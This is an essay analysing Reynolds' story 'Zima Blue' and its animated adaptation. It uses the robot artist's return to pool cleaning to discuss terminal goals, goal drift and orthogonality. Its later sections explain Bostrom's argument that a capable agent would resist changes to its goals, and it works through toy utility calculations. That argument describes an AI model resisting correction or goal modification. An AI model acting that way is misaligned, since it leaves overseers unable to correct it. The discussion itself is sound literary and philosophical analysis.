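# "Zima Blue": Alastair Reynolds' story of a robot artist who returns to its first task

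## What happens in "Zima Blue", and how does the episode change the story?

"Zima Blue" is a 2005 science fiction story by the Welsh writer Alastair Reynolds. Zima, its central figure, is a celebrated artist who turns out to be a pool-cleaning robot that several generations of owners improved. He ends his career by giving up his intelligence and returning to the pool. In 2019 the director Robert Valley adapted the story as an animated short for the Netflix anthology series *Love, Death & Robots*. The plot bears on a question in the theory of artificial intelligence, whether a machine would keep its original goal as it grew more capable. The story and the film differ on some of the details that affect the answer.

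Reynolds has a doctorate in astronomy and worked as an astrophysicist for the European Space Agency before he became a full-time writer, according to his publisher's page *Alastair Reynolds*. "Zima Blue" appeared in the fourth issue of *Postscripts*, a magazine edited by Peter Crowther, in summer 2005, according to *Zima Blue* on the bibliography site Author Wars. Night Shade Books made it the title story of Reynolds' first collection in September 2006. A slightly longer British edition followed in 2008, according to Reynolds' own website, or 2009, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Reynolds, Alastair*. Duncan Lawie reviewed the collection for Strange Horizons alongside another Reynolds book from the same period and thought "Zima Blue" was the best story in either.

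### The story

The narrator is Carrie Clay, a journalist who began on a newspaper on Mars and has since worked for hundreds of others. Reynolds, in *Zima Blue and Other Stories*, begins her account near its end. Zima unveiled his final work a week ago, in a swimming pool ringed by viewing stands on an island. Now the tourist ships are heading back to interstellar space, and the disappointed critics are packing their bags. In the pool, a pale body swims face down from one end to the other, so slowly that a visitor might take it for a corpse. Carrie comes back every day to watch for hours, and wonders how she will tell the story and who will buy it.

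Carrie's narration then goes back two weeks, to the waterlogged planet Murjek. Murjek is known only for its copy of Venice, the 171st known and one of only three built entirely of white marble. Zima has chosen it for his last work and his retirement from public life. Carrie has hoped for an interview for years, but so have several thousand other people now in the city, and Zima is not talking to anyone. Then a waiter in the Piazza San Marco brings her a small blue card instead of the bill. Zima wants to see her, and she is to be at the Rialto Bridge in two hours.

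The blue of the card is a powdery aquamarine that the art world knows as Zima's own. He made his name with it by painting larger and larger murals. During what most people call his Blue Period, Reynolds writes, sheets of blue twenty kilometres high stood over private islands and rose out of stormy seas, and sponsors competed to pay for the next one. Later panels needed special machinery to hold them up against gravity and weather. They extended beyond the atmosphere into space and curved around the viewer until they filled the entire view. By the time Carrie meets Zima, she describes him as someone who has painted whole planets.

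Zima receives Carrie in a chalet full of thousand-year-old furniture. He says he chose her because she kept asking nicely and her work has always seemed truthful to him. He adds that people near the ends of their lives have often trusted her to set the record straight. Carrie points out that he has announced a retirement and said nothing about dying. Zima answers that it would be a withdrawal from public life either way. He doesn't elaborate, and even afterwards it is hard to say whether Carrie has witnessed a retirement or a death.

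Then Zima shows Carrie the pool. A small yellow robot is still gluing tiles in the far corner, and many of the tiles it has laid are chipped or cracked. Carrie sees the pool as a comedown, but in Reynolds' story Zima calls it "where the quest ends", the point his earlier work was leading to. He calls his old murals loud, popular and soulless, and adds that coming from the heart did not make them good. Carrie has privately thought much the same. She still believes Zima is a man with machine parts, and has always felt that only those parts made his art distinctive, as if people were praising a picture because the painter had held the brush in his teeth.

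Carrie has it the wrong way round, because Zima started as a machine, built on Earth before she was born. A talented young hobbyist with an interest in practical robotics made him to clean a swimming pool, at a time when many people were trying to develop artificial intelligence. The young man used what he learned from the machine in other household robots, and these grew into a business that sold first a mail-order kit and, a year later, a ready-made domestic robot. Within ten years the firm's products were all over the world. The inventor kept the pool cleaner throughout and repeatedly tried out new hardware and software on it, until it was the cleverest thing he had built and the only one he refused to strip for parts.

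When the inventor died, the robot went to his daughter, who made it cleverer still, and then to his grandson, who lived on Mars. Zima compares himself at this stage to an heirloom or a pet, and in Reynolds' account of the interview he says his owners "added things to me". He became legally independent only when he reached a certain level of intelligence, and could then improve himself. Other people therefore made the early changes that led from pool cleaner to artist, for purposes of their own such as testing a new component, and Zima made the later ones.

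The pool on Murjek is the one Zima used to clean. He went looking for it, found the site in a place once called Silicon Valley, and dug through two metres of topsoil to reach it. He explains that ceramics last and that the hard part was finding the pool. The tiles are bathroom-grade ceramic from a Californian garden, and Carrie notices that they are Zima Blue, the color that the galaxy associates with a great artist and that had by then covered planets.

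The yellow robot has finished by nightfall. Zima will have the pool sealed the next day, flood it the day after, and then cycle the water until it is clear enough. After that he will prepare for what he calls his performance, which is what Carrie is watching on the first page. Zima has gone into the water and given up the mind that he and his owners had built, and what remains of him is swimming lengths of the pool.

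### Carrie and the AM

A second thread concerns Carrie's own mind. She depends on an AM, short for Aide Memoire, a device that stores and retrieves information for her. She consults it by thought, often about trivial things. It has gaps, and in the Piazza neither she nor the AM can recall the name of an old artist who drew endless waterfalls and interlocking lizards (the description suggests M. C. Escher). She tells Zima that she also keeps an AM at hand in interviews so that no one can dispute what was said.

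Zima does not allow Carrie's recording device in the house, so his robot makes her leave it behind before the flight to the island. Zima explains that he wanted to talk to her, not to a recording device. When she mentions disputes over what people have told her, he replies that they won't matter with his story. She presses him for the real reason he chose her, and he says he would like to help her.

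Carrie dismissed the AM altogether the day before the opening scene. Out of habit, she still queries it for the name of that first newspaper on Mars, gets nothing, and needs a moment to remember why. "You're on your own, Carrie," she says to herself. The order of events suggests that this is the help Zima had in mind, and that he talked her into living with a memory that fails. This fits Reynolds' afterword, where he describes the story as being about "the fallibility of memory".

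The AM matters to the robot's half of the plot partly because Carrie's decision parallels Zima's. She gives up a machine that had been doing part of her thinking, and she is still Carrie afterwards, though somewhat forgetful and a bit lost. Zima gives up much more, and it is far from clear whether he is still Zima. A reader who has just seen her cope without the AM may be readier to see his decision as a choice about how to live than as a breakdown or a suicide.

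The other concerns evidence. Everything the reader learns about the pool cleaner comes from Zima, who tells Carrie what he knows about a time when he was a much simpler machine. Carrie then writes it down with no recording to check it against. The account of what the little robot was like, and of what the pool was to it, therefore rests on Carrie's memory of Zima's memory, in a story whose author says that memory is unreliable. Zima may be right about his past, but the plot offers no independent way to confirm his explanation of why he goes back.

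### The episode

Netflix released Valley's ten-minute film on 15 March 2019 as part of the first season. Philip Gelatt wrote the script, Passion Animation Studios in England produced the animation, and Kevin Michael Richardson and Emma Thornett voiced Zima and the reporter. Cara Speller, the studio's executive producer, told Collider that the story was a favourite of the series' creator, Tim Miller, who suggested it for Valley. Her studio received the text in January 2017 and delivered the final cut in August 2018. Valley said in the same interview that the hard part was cutting a twenty-page story to eight or nine minutes of screen time. He wanted to stay as close to Reynolds' story as he could, but had to drop many parts he found interesting.

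The episode drops the AM. The reporter, now called Claire Markham, doesn't struggle with her own memory, so Zima is the only character who gives anything up. The episode also shows the robot's early life, which a character recounts over an evening in the story. Because viewers see the pool, the tiles and the little machine, they have less reason to wonder whether Zima remembers them correctly.

Valley and Gelatt otherwise keep the story's outline. Zima begins with portraits and moves on to murals with abstract shapes in a single blue, which grow until they include asteroids and even nebulas. People assume that he is a man with cybernetic enhancements. He tells Claire that he is a machine built to clean the tiles of a pool, and that those tiles, whose makers called the color Zima Blue, were the first thing he ever saw. Theme Ontology's *Zima Blue*, an entry in a catalogue of themes in fiction,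 notes that he speaks of a "search for truth" that led him to his last work. In the printed story, he describes his motive in nearly the same way, as a quest that ends at the pool.

The episode replaces Reynolds' inventor, a young man with a mail-order business, with a young woman who fills her home with robots and is especially fond of this one, as the newsletter writer accidentprone recounts in *The Ego Death of Zima Blue*. Her sex makes no difference to the robot's goals, though omitting the business might matter slightly. In the story, the pool cleaner is primarily a test-bed, and its owner grows fond of it as he uses it, whereas the episode shows the owner's affection from the start. That makes it easier to see Zima as a child raised by a series of parents, and accidentprone does compare his owners to parents.

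The episode makes a larger change to Zima's body. In the story's opening scene, the swimmer Carrie watches still has a human outline, pale and face down, and she doesn't mention any scrubbing. In the episode, Zima enters the water and takes himself apart until only the original pool cleaner is left, and it starts scrubbing the tiles. Viewers therefore see him return to a *task*, while someone who knew only Reynolds' first pages might say he had returned to a place or a color. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use Zima as an example of a machine returning to its first goal, because viewers see that goal on screen, while readers of the story's opening have to infer it later from the robot's history.

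In the film, Zima says that he will shut down his higher brain functions, keeping just enough of his mind to appreciate his surroundings and take some simple pleasure in doing a job well. The end state sounds much more limited in accidentprone's description of a machine with "barely enough intelligence to steer itself". Plenty of real pool robots can steer, and hardly anyone supposes that they enjoy it. Reynolds' opening scene doesn't settle how much of a mind is left either, because the swimmer turns at the end of each length but nobody in the stands can tell whether it is aware of the water.

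The spectators react to this uncertainty in opposite ways. In the film, by accidentprone's description, they look on aghast as Zima shuts down the brain that made him rich and famous. They see him destroy himself within minutes. In the story, the crowd has a week to get used to his transformation and finds it dull. Most people go home. A few, including Carrie, keep coming back, and some of them feel that the artist must be planning one last surprise. They assume that the swimmer is still carrying out a clever plan and that Zima has not really given up his mind. That is a natural assumption to make about someone so intelligent, though it may be wrong.

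### Three terms for what Zima wants

Writers on artificial intelligence use "agent" for anything that pursues goals, whether a person, an animal or a machine, and they sort an agent's goals by why it has them.

A *terminal goal*, also called a terminal value or final goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. Cleaning the pool is a terminal goal for Zima if, back in the water, he wants the tiles clean for no further reason.

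An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants only because it helps achieve another goal. For Zima, digging through two metres of Californian topsoil is an instrumental goal, because its only purpose is to reach the pool underneath.

*Goal preservation* means that an agent acts to stop anyone or anything from changing its present terminal goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. When Zima tells Carrie about his owners, he doesn't mention the little robot resisting the daughter's improvements. It would have been preserving its goal if it had resisted them for fear that a cleverer machine would stop caring about tiles.

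## Who has cited the story in discussions of AI, and what else has it been taken to mean?

Clear mentions of "Zima Blue" are rare in writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The best documented one is on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed. *Fiction (Topic)*, the site's index of posts about fiction, includes a question that the user Mati_Roy posted on 29 October 2021: "What are fiction stories related to AI alignment?" Someone answered what appears to be this question with the episode's title and its place in the series, and warned that even knowing the theme might be a spoiler. They didn't name the theme or explain how the episode relates to alignment.

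The warning might refer to Zima's return to his first task, but it would make just as much sense if the writer only wanted to hide that the artist is a machine. So the answer can't count as an argument that Zima preserves a terminal goal. In other replies, one person recommended the online novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* as a story about a partially aligned AI that takes over the world before its creators expect it to. Another had reread Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and was surprised to find an alignment story in it. A third asked what "related" meant.

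By March 2025 the index held more than a hundred posts, several of them about a single work, such as Jeffrey Heninger's on what *The Lord of the Rings* teaches about AI alignment and Ben Smith's on the animated series *Pantheon*. None of the titles mentions "Zima Blue". This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that alignment writers often cite the episode, because people may well discuss it in comments or in posts about something else.

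AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has a curated collection called *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*. The group found mainstream works by asking for suggestions on social media, and it generally includes a work if it finds enough in it that is plausible or "correctly evocative". It also rates how strongly it recommends each work, though it calls the ratings very rough. If "Zima Blue" is in the collection, its inclusion would amount to a recommendation but would not show what the recommender thought the story was about.

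*SciFi-Benchmark*, by the robotics researchers Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), includes a much longer list, compiled to test whether language models make better decisions than fictional machines. The researchers had a language model list works in which a robot or an AI behaves well or badly, recall each machine's decisions, and invent alternatives. People then voted on which choices they would want a machine to make. The fictional machines' decisions agreed with the voters 21.2 percent of the time, compared with 79.4 percent for the language model tested. The list has 824 entries but none for "Zima Blue". It does include Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man", three of Reynolds' novels, *Love, Death & Robots* as a whole, and separate entries for two of the series' episodes, "Sonnie's Edge" and "Beyond the Aquila Rift" (based on another Reynolds story).

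That doesn't amount to a verdict on the story, since neither of the two listed episodes is mainly about a robot and the language model produced the list from memory.

The model may even have recalled Zima's decision when the researchers asked it about the series as a whole. Either way, the benchmark fits his case poorly, because it is meant to test whether a machine's choice is ethical, and Zima's choice affects hardly anyone else. The closest published example is WALL-E, the waste-compacting robot of the 2008 film, who finds a living plant and has to weigh it against his job. One option the language model generated for him is to adopt cultivating life as a new directive.

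Writers outside research connect the episode with AI more readily, though they are mostly thinking about how AI affects people. In The Elysian's *What is the value of art in the age of AI?*, the host watches it with John Adkins of the newsletter Animation Obsessive and takes it to be about the value that humanity and art gain or lose among robots. The newsletter writer accidentprone, who claims not to care about understanding AI, reads it as a warning about "giving too much power to things that don't need it". That reading is odd, because the robot uses his power to paint and then gives it up.

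### Reynolds' own account

In his afterword, Reynolds explains where the story came from without mentioning alignment or the goals of machines. He had long wanted to write about a robot that becomes a family heirloom, though he knew Asimov had already used the idea in "The Bicentennial Man". This didn't put him off, because he thinks science fiction depends less on new ideas than on new ways to think about old ones. But he had no new way to think about this one, so he didn't write the story for years. The missing half came to him while he was swimming to clear his mind, because he couldn't think of anything to write.

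Reynolds may therefore have put a pool in the story simply because he was in one. That possibility is a reason to be cautious about treating the plot as a considered theory of machine goals, although an author can hit on a good example by accident.

The color has a different origin. The story mentions a man who searched despairingly for a shade of blue he had glimpsed in childhood and eventually found it on a beetle in a natural history museum. Reynolds thinks something like this happened to the neurologist Oliver Sacks, whom he remembers talking about it on television. He apologizes in case he has the details wrong, but considers the uncertainty fitting in a story about fallible memory.

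Memory does explain how the blue gets into Zima's work. In *The Missing Piece of Labor in a Posthuman World*, Aguilar Alcalá (2021) points out that Zima first puts the color on an almost finished canvas by mistake, a detail the film omits. Zima tells Carrie that it felt like a "short circuit to some intense, primal memory". A memory too faint to recognise could have that effect and keep him painting the same shape for years.

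It explains the ending much less well. The man in the anecdote only had to see the beetle. Zima has found his blue once he has dug out the pool, and he could keep his mind and look at the tiles whenever he liked, so something other than forgetting has to explain why he goes into the water as a simpler machine.

### Asimov's robot and Reynolds' robot

Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) follows a household robot named Andrew Martin, whose owners discover that he can carve wood beautifully. He earns money from his carvings, buys his freedom, starts to wear clothes, and designs artificial organs that make his body more like a human one. He most wants the law to recognise him as a human being, and he concludes that people will never grant this to someone who can't die, so he has a surgeon alter his brain to make it slowly fail. The World President declares him a man on his two-hundredth birthday,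 shortly before his death.

Reynolds took more from this than the heirloom. Andrew and Zima are both domestic machines who turn out to be artists, become legally independent and take charge of their own improvement, and each finally gives up a mind that might have lasted indefinitely. But Andrew does so to be accepted as human, a status people have refused him for most of his life. Zima has that status without asking for it, because the public takes him for a man with machine parts, and he gives it up along with his mind.

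The two robots also differ over which of their wants matter most. Andrew's makers built him to serve, but by the end he cares far more about an aspiration he developed later. Asimov's robots have to protect their own existence, and Andrew justifies accepting the death of his body by arguing that the death of his aspirations would be worse. Zima's ambitions as an artist are just as much his own, yet he treats them as a detour on the way back to the pool. A reader who finds Andrew's reasoning persuasive has some reason to doubt Zima's, because it isn't obvious why a want should count for more just because it came first.

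In a review for Strange Horizons, Duncan Lawie calls "Zima Blue" a meditation on the definition of character and on how each of us "changes or petrifies over time", a reading that would fit either robot. He also notes that the collection contains no godlike artificial intelligence, only occasional machines that become conscious. His other example is "Spirey and the Queen", in which people keep upgrading their weapons during a centuries-long war until the weapons are no longer quite the tools their makers think they are.

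Lawie doesn't say whether he thinks Zima changes or petrifies, and there is a case for each. Going back to the pool is the most drastic change Zima ever makes to himself, but afterwards he will probably never do anything new. Lawie's reading has the merit of including Carrie as well, but it is too broad to explain why Zima chooses pool cleaning in particular.

### Renunciation and ego death

Two essays on the film interpret the ending as a kind of wisdom. One of them, *"Zima Blue": A Path Forward*, from New York University's Gallatin School, compares Zima's decision with the teaching of the Bhagavad-Gita, a Hindu scripture in which Krishna counsels the warrior Arjuna. In the essay's account, Krishna wants Arjuna to give up worldly desire and go on acting. Zima fits this quite well, because he gives up fame and a godlike body but goes on working.

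The essayist also draws on the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's idea that a technology which extends one human capacity amputates another. Each upgrade lets Zima paint on a larger scale, but he grows less satisfied with the results. The practical advice for readers comes from Jenny Odell's *How to Do Nothing*, which recommends withdrawing from the attention economy and turning one's attention to something else.

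This explains why Zima goes back to *work*, which the memory reading leaves out. It fits his stated motive less well, because a worker who looks forward to some simple pleasure in the job hasn't entirely given up desire. The essayist also calls cleaning the pool Zima's "innate purpose", but his first owner gave him that purpose and could have built him for a different task.

accidentprone sees the same scene as ego death, the loss of one's sense of being a separate self, in which Zima exchanges a growing desire for greatness for simplicity. Other viewers have said that he is recovering his childhood. accidentprone agrees up to a point, but objects that a child "would not want to be stuck cleaning a pool all day". Zima has lived for over a century by then and has had enough of human experience. He wants, in accidentprone's words, "the singular purpose that he was made for".

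This reading comes closest to the claim that Zima has kept a terminal goal, and it comes from someone with no interest in the theory behind that claim. It still assumes that a machine wants to do whatever its maker built it to do. Ego death is also hard to reconcile with the film, where Zima means to keep a bit of his mind, because a self that can enjoy the tiles should remain.

### Was there anything to go back to?

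Academic critics have paid more attention to what Zima thinks he has lost. Fiebig's *Zima Blue e a reflexão sobre o retorno ao essencialismo tecnológico* (2020) uses the episode to reflect on a return to "technological essentialism". The phrase suggests a machine with a core nature that survives its upgrades. If Zima has one, going back to the pool would be a way of being himself.

Iosif (2024), in *Between the Non-Human and the New Human*, looks for the core by starting from the island where Zima gives his last performance. Carrie describes the island as turtle-shaped, which reminds Iosif of the saying "turtles all the way down", in which the world rests on a turtle, that turtle rests on a larger one, and so on without end. Philosophers use the saying for an infinite regress, where everything depends on something further back. Iosif thinks Zima faces such a regress in his own past and is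 trying to reach the bottom of it.

She combines this with primal repression, a psychoanalytic term for the first experience a mind shuts out, on which all its later repressions build. Human beings can't recover that experience because it dates from before they could speak, but Iosif thinks Zima can, because he has endless resources and a scientific record to fill the gaps in his memory.

This argument gives the story a good reason to be about a machine, which the spiritual readings don't really do. A person could renounce fame or lose an ego, but only something whose construction was documented could hope to look up its own beginning. The argument depends heavily on that record, however, and Carrie knows Zima's past only from what he tells her. Iosif also describes Zima's goal as a return to an inanimate state. That suits the corpse-like swimmer on Reynolds' opening page better than the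 film's little robot, which starts work immediately.

Aguilar Alcalá doubts that the bottom of the chain exists. He follows the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, for whom a human subject is incomplete from the start and tends to mistake this lack for the loss of something it once had. On this account, Zima began to long for the tiles only when he became aware enough to feel that something was missing. His increasingly large murals were attempts to regain the tiles and the clear sense of purpose he believes he once had. Aguilar Alcalá also takes a Marxist interest in the ending, noting that Zima speaks of "pleasure" and "task" together, as if labor itself had been the aim of his art.

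Zima's discovery of the tiles doesn't refute the Lacanian account. It proves that the tiles were real, but not that the pool cleaner was ever content among them, and Zima hopes to recover that contentment. The account is weak because it treats every desire in the same way. It would apply equally to an artist who kept painting blue squares for ever, so it can't explain why Zima stops.

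## Would a machine that protects its goal do what Zima does?

If accidentprone is right that Zima wants the purpose he was made for, cleaning the pool was his terminal goal all along. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a capable machine would usually try to keep its terminal goals. He builds on two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro about the goals that advanced machines would tend to share.

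The argument starts with an agent that wants some future outcome. If it keeps its present goal, it will keep working toward that outcome, and if it acquires a different goal, it will probably do something else. When it decides whether to allow the change, it can only judge by the goal it has now. By that standard the change looks like a loss, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. A machine that wanted clean tiles would refuse an update that made it want to paint, even if it knew it would enjoy painting afterwards.

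Bostrom gives the argument in words, but it is easy to write as an inequality. Let U be the agent's utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Let V be some other utility function that it might adopt. Then, usually,

E[U | later self pursues U] > E[U | later self pursues V]

where E stands for the expected value. The agent scores both futures by U, however well the second would score by V. The comparison also takes for granted that the later self is about equally capable in both cases, and this matters a lot for Zima.

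The argument covers only terminal goals. An agent will drop an instrumental goal whenever it finds a better way to achieve its terminal goals, so Zima's move from portraits to murals wouldn't count against the argument if both were means to something else.

Bostrom thinks a machine can sometimes have stronger reasons to change a goal than to keep it. If other agents can inspect its goals, it might adopt the goal of honoring its promises so that they will trust it enough to make a deal. It may also want to satisfy or frustrate others' preferences about its goals. And if a goal takes up a lot of memory and is unlikely ever to matter, the machine may do better to delete it. These reasons have little to do with Zima, who isn't negotiating with anyone and whose public would rather he kept painting.

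Bostrom's remaining exception fits Zima much better. An agent may have a terminal goal about its own goals, such as wanting to be motivated by compassion. Similarly, someone who decides to have a child may not care much about children yet, but may expect to value the child for its own sake and want to become a person who does. Zima could be an artist who doesn't yet care about clean tiles above everything else but wants to become something that does. In that case his choice makes sense, but he is adopting the goal of cleaning a pool to satisfy another goal he has now, rather than preserving a goal he already had.

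### Intelligence and what it is for

Bostrom also argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any terminal goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a very intelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire gives the thesis some support, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if Hume were wrong, the thesis would hold as long as a very strong standing desire could drive an agent however much it knew.

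Zima illustrates this only in part. Carrie sees the pool as a comedown because she expects a great artist to want great things, and on Bostrom's view no amount of intelligence guarantees that. But Zima doesn't combine a great mind with a humble job for long, because he gets rid of the mind in order to do the job. A machine that cleaned the pool for a century and kept its intelligence would be a much better example. Bostrom allows for cases like Zima's, noting that an intelligent mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid" might not stay intelligent for very long.

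He also argues that most agents have an instrumental reason to become more intelligent, since better decisions make them more likely to get what they want. He again allows exceptions. An agent with good expert advice may not need to know much itself, and an agent might prefer to be less intelligent if intelligence takes time, effort or storage. His example is the larva of the sea squirt, a small marine animal. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

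That is remarkably close to the plot of "Zima Blue", but the sea squirt has an obvious reason. A brain uses a lot of energy, and an animal stuck to a rock has less use for one. Nobody in either version of the story suggests that Zima is short of energy or storage. Show Snob's *Love, Death & Robots* (2019), a recap of the first season, suggests that his intelligence reduces his enjoyment. It mentions studies in which more intelligent people find it harder to take simple joy in daily things, but doesn't name them. Another possible drawback is that a clever machine might lose interest in the pool and leave.

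### What happens to the first goal

The pool cleaner doesn't protect its goal in either version, but this doesn't count against Bostrom's argument, which applies to agents that can foresee what a change would do to them. A machine that has only just acquired color vision presumably can't. It might even have welcomed the early upgrades in the film. According to Robinson's *Love, Death & Robots Episode 14*, the owner made them so that the robot could do its task better, and the robot used its new brain to devise new ways of cleaning the pool. The printed story gives less reason to think the robot would have welcomed its upgrades, since the inventor there mostly wants to test components.

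Zima's behavior is harder to explain once he is clever enough to follow Bostrom's reasoning and legally free to act on it. If cleaning that pool was still his terminal goal, he should have looked for the pool or started to prepare. Instead, he improved himself further and became a painter. According to Show Snob, he is also said to have undergone procedures that let him enter extreme environments without a suit, which would help him paint in space but do little to help him clean a pool.

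In the printed story, Zima first uses the blue by accident, which suggests that he wasn't knowingly gathering the money and fame he would need to find the site and dig it up. A forgotten goal might still attract him in some way, but it couldn't have guided the sort of deliberate planning that Bostrom describes.

The plot seems more likely to involve goal drift, a gradual change in what an agent pursues that nobody decided on. By the time Zima could defend the goal of cleaning pools, he probably no longer had it (if the first machine had a goal at all). This is compatible with Bostrom's argument, but makes it less reassuring for anyone who hopes that a machine will keep the goal its makers gave it. A machine has a reason to protect whatever goals it has once it can protect them, and these may not be the ones it started with.

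In Show Snob's account of the film, Zima says that with each owner's changes the machine "became more me". Bostrom suggests that for software agents that can swap bodies and memories, keeping the same goals might be a key part of survival. By that standard, the upgrades may have slowly ended the pool cleaner, and going back would revive it. But by Zima's own standard, removing the upgrades should leave less of him, which is a problem for readers who think he goes back to the pool to be himself.

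The ending is harder to square with Bostrom's account, because Zima gives up the intelligence he could have used to look after the pool. A modest goal isn't usually a good enough reason to do that. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about a small region, such as its home planet, would have reason to collect resources from elsewhere, which it could use to plan better or to build defenses that "safeguard the privileged real estate". Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might go on checking that it had made them, if it had no better use for its resources. Zima can paint planets, so if he wanted above all to keep the pool clean, one might expect him to build a roof over it, store plenty of spare parts and keep tourists away.

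### A hundred years of cleaning

Zima might still be acting rationally, depending on what he wants. Suppose he is choosing what to do for the next 100 years, or 36,500 days, and a simple pool cleaner scrubs 10,000 tiles a day.

If Zima's utility function counts tiles cleaned, going back to being one simple machine would score 365 million. If he stayed clever, he could run 1,000 such machines, which would clean 365 billion tiles over the same period. Simplifying himself would lose 99.9 percent of that total, so he should stay clever. He should probably also leave the cleaning to the machines, since he would get more tiles cleaned by managing them.

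Now suppose his utility function counts only the days that *this* machine spends scrubbing *this* pool. Other machines add nothing. A simple Zima scores 36,500 if he never breaks down. A clever Zima can scrub just as well, but he may get bored or start thinking about murals again. Say that at the end of each year there is a 10 percent chance that he leaves for good. He is certain to be there for the first year, has a 90 percent chance of being there for the second and an 81 percent chance for the third. Adding up all 100 years gives

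365 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹⁹) ≈ 3,650 days

so simplifying is worth about ten times as much as staying clever. Bostrom's two pieces of advice, to keep one's goals and to become more intelligent, normally point the same way. Here they conflict, because Zima has to choose between a capable later self that may want something else and a limited one that will stay put.

The result also holds if the chance of leaving is much lower. At 1 percent a year, a clever Zima can expect about 23,100 days in the pool, more than a third below the maximum. The assumption that a simple machine never breaks down matters more. If it has a 10 percent chance each year of failing for good, with nobody to repair it, it also gets about 3,650 days, and Zima gains nothing by becoming simple. With a 20 percent chance it gets about 1,825 days, so he would do better to stay clever and repair himself.

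It also matters that the goal involves both the machine and the pool. If Zima only wanted this pool to be clean, no matter who cleaned it, he could assign a robot to the job, replace it when it wore out, and never get in himself.

Even with the narrow goal, Zima seems to have a better option than simplifying himself. He could keep his intelligence and change only his goals, so that he would never want to leave. He would then get the full 36,500 days and could do his own repairs. Such a mind is possible if intelligence and goals are independent, but Bostrom notes that a possible combination isn't necessarily easy to build. Zima may not know how to make a genius who is content with cleaning tiles, but he knows that someone once built a simple machine that cleaned them. If so, going back to the old design would be the cautious choice. It would also mean that he gives up his mind because he can't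 trust it, which is a sadder ending than the one most viewers describe.

Zima's history is weak evidence that he would leave. He ended up far from the pool, but in the printed story the inventor's family may have taken him to Mars before he could have any say.

### Could Zima change his terminal goal on purpose?

All of this assumes that Zima has to serve his terminal goal and can't question it. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Totschnig (2020) thinks that a sufficiently general machine could question its terminal goal. Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can work out for itself how to do the job they gave it. Totschnig prefers Kant's stronger sense, in which being autonomous means being able to "give oneself the law" and decide one's own ultimate goal.

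Totschnig argues against what he calls the finality argument, that a rational agent will never change a terminal goal because only a higher goal could justify the change and there is none. Bostrom's 2012 claim was weaker. He wrote only that agents have a reason to resist such changes, and he listed cases in which they might not, such as when an agent has preferences about its own goals. Totschnig's more distinctive claim is that an agent's goals depend on how it understands the world, so learning can change them even if the agent never set out to change.

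This could happen, for example, if the meaning of the goal changes. Totschnig borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, about a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. If it uses up all the paper and all the people, it has to decide whether the bent wires it goes on making are still paperclips, and nobody can predict what it will decide. Totschnig argues that precise measurements don't settle the question for good, because technical terms rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong.

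Zima's pool raises a similar question. Someone built the first machine to keep a pool clean for swimmers. The pool on Murjek has an audience, but it is hard to imagine anyone else using it after the performance. If Zima thought his task was to keep a pool fit for swimmers, he might conclude that he had nothing left to do. He seems to understand the task much more literally, as scrubbing those particular tiles.

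Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence would know that a goal is "not a brute fact" and needs some value behind it, so it would adopt only goals that it considered valid. He expects it to revise its first goal for this reason under any of the main theories of where values come from (the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will). He thinks we therefore needn't fear a machine that turns the universe into paperclips, but we can't count on a loyal servant either.

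The weak step in Totschnig's argument is from knowing that a goal lacks a justification to no longer caring about it. Someone who agreed with Hume could accept that Zima's task began with a hobbyist who wanted a clean pool, but deny that knowing this would make Zima want to do the task any less. Totschnig needs the knowledge to change what the machine wants, and he doesn't really show that it must. In the story, Zima finds out where the task came from and becomes more attached to it.

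Still, Zima judges what is worth doing, much as Totschnig expects a fully autonomous machine to. He calls his murals soulless, although they made him famous, and turns to a task nobody is asking him to do. Oddly, he uses this freedom once and then gives it up, since a pool cleaner can't reconsider whether to clean pools.

Dennis, a computer scientist at Liverpool, agrees with part of the conclusion for different reasons in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), a reply published alongside the paper. She points out that no agent has a perfect model of the world, so an agent might refuse every action it believed would change its utility function and still take one that did. She also notes that real systems rarely work out the best possible action. They may settle for one that is good enough because time is short, or avoid a risky one with a higher expected score. Machines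 built like this could alter their goals by accident, and sometimes on purpose.

She is less sure that superintelligence rules out a rigid goal. She too finds it hard to picture a superintelligent machine with a fixed idea of a paperclip, but says this "failure of imagination" may not prove that none could exist. She also does not accept that an agent must be able to change its ultimate goal to count as fully autonomous. A machine that always aimed to serve humanity might make paperclips for a while, decide there were enough, and move on to something else. Most people would call that machine autonomous, although its ultimate goal had not changed.

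Dennis's account fits Zima better on the whole. Imperfect foresight would explain how a pool cleaner became an artist without anyone, including the robot, choosing that outcome. Her idea of layered goals also suggests a simpler explanation of his later career. He may be pursuing what the film calls a search for truth throughout, trying portraits and then murals and dropping each when it fails. He could then leave art behind without changing his terminal goal, and that goal wouldn't have to be cleaning.

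She also notes that in some branches of AI, a goal is a state of the world that an agent either has or hasn't brought about, instead of a quantity to maximize. Zima speaks of a quest that ends, which sounds like a goal of this kind. Once he has found the pool, he no longer needs the mind that found it, like the sea squirt on its rock. On Totschnig's account, it is less clear why a machine that had learned to judge its own goals would want to lose that ability.

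But finishing his search gives Zima no particular reason to start scrubbing. He could switch himself off, or sit and look at the pool. In the film, he expects simple pleasure from the task, which would be a reason to scrub. If he is after that pleasure, he has moved closer to wireheading, which means producing the feeling of success directly, than to protecting a goal.

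## Did the pool cleaner have a goal to return to?

Bostrom's argument and the tile-counting example both start from an agent that already has a goal, which the first pool cleaner may not have had. Zima says it could barely steer itself, and a machine can scrub a pool for years without aiming to get it clean.

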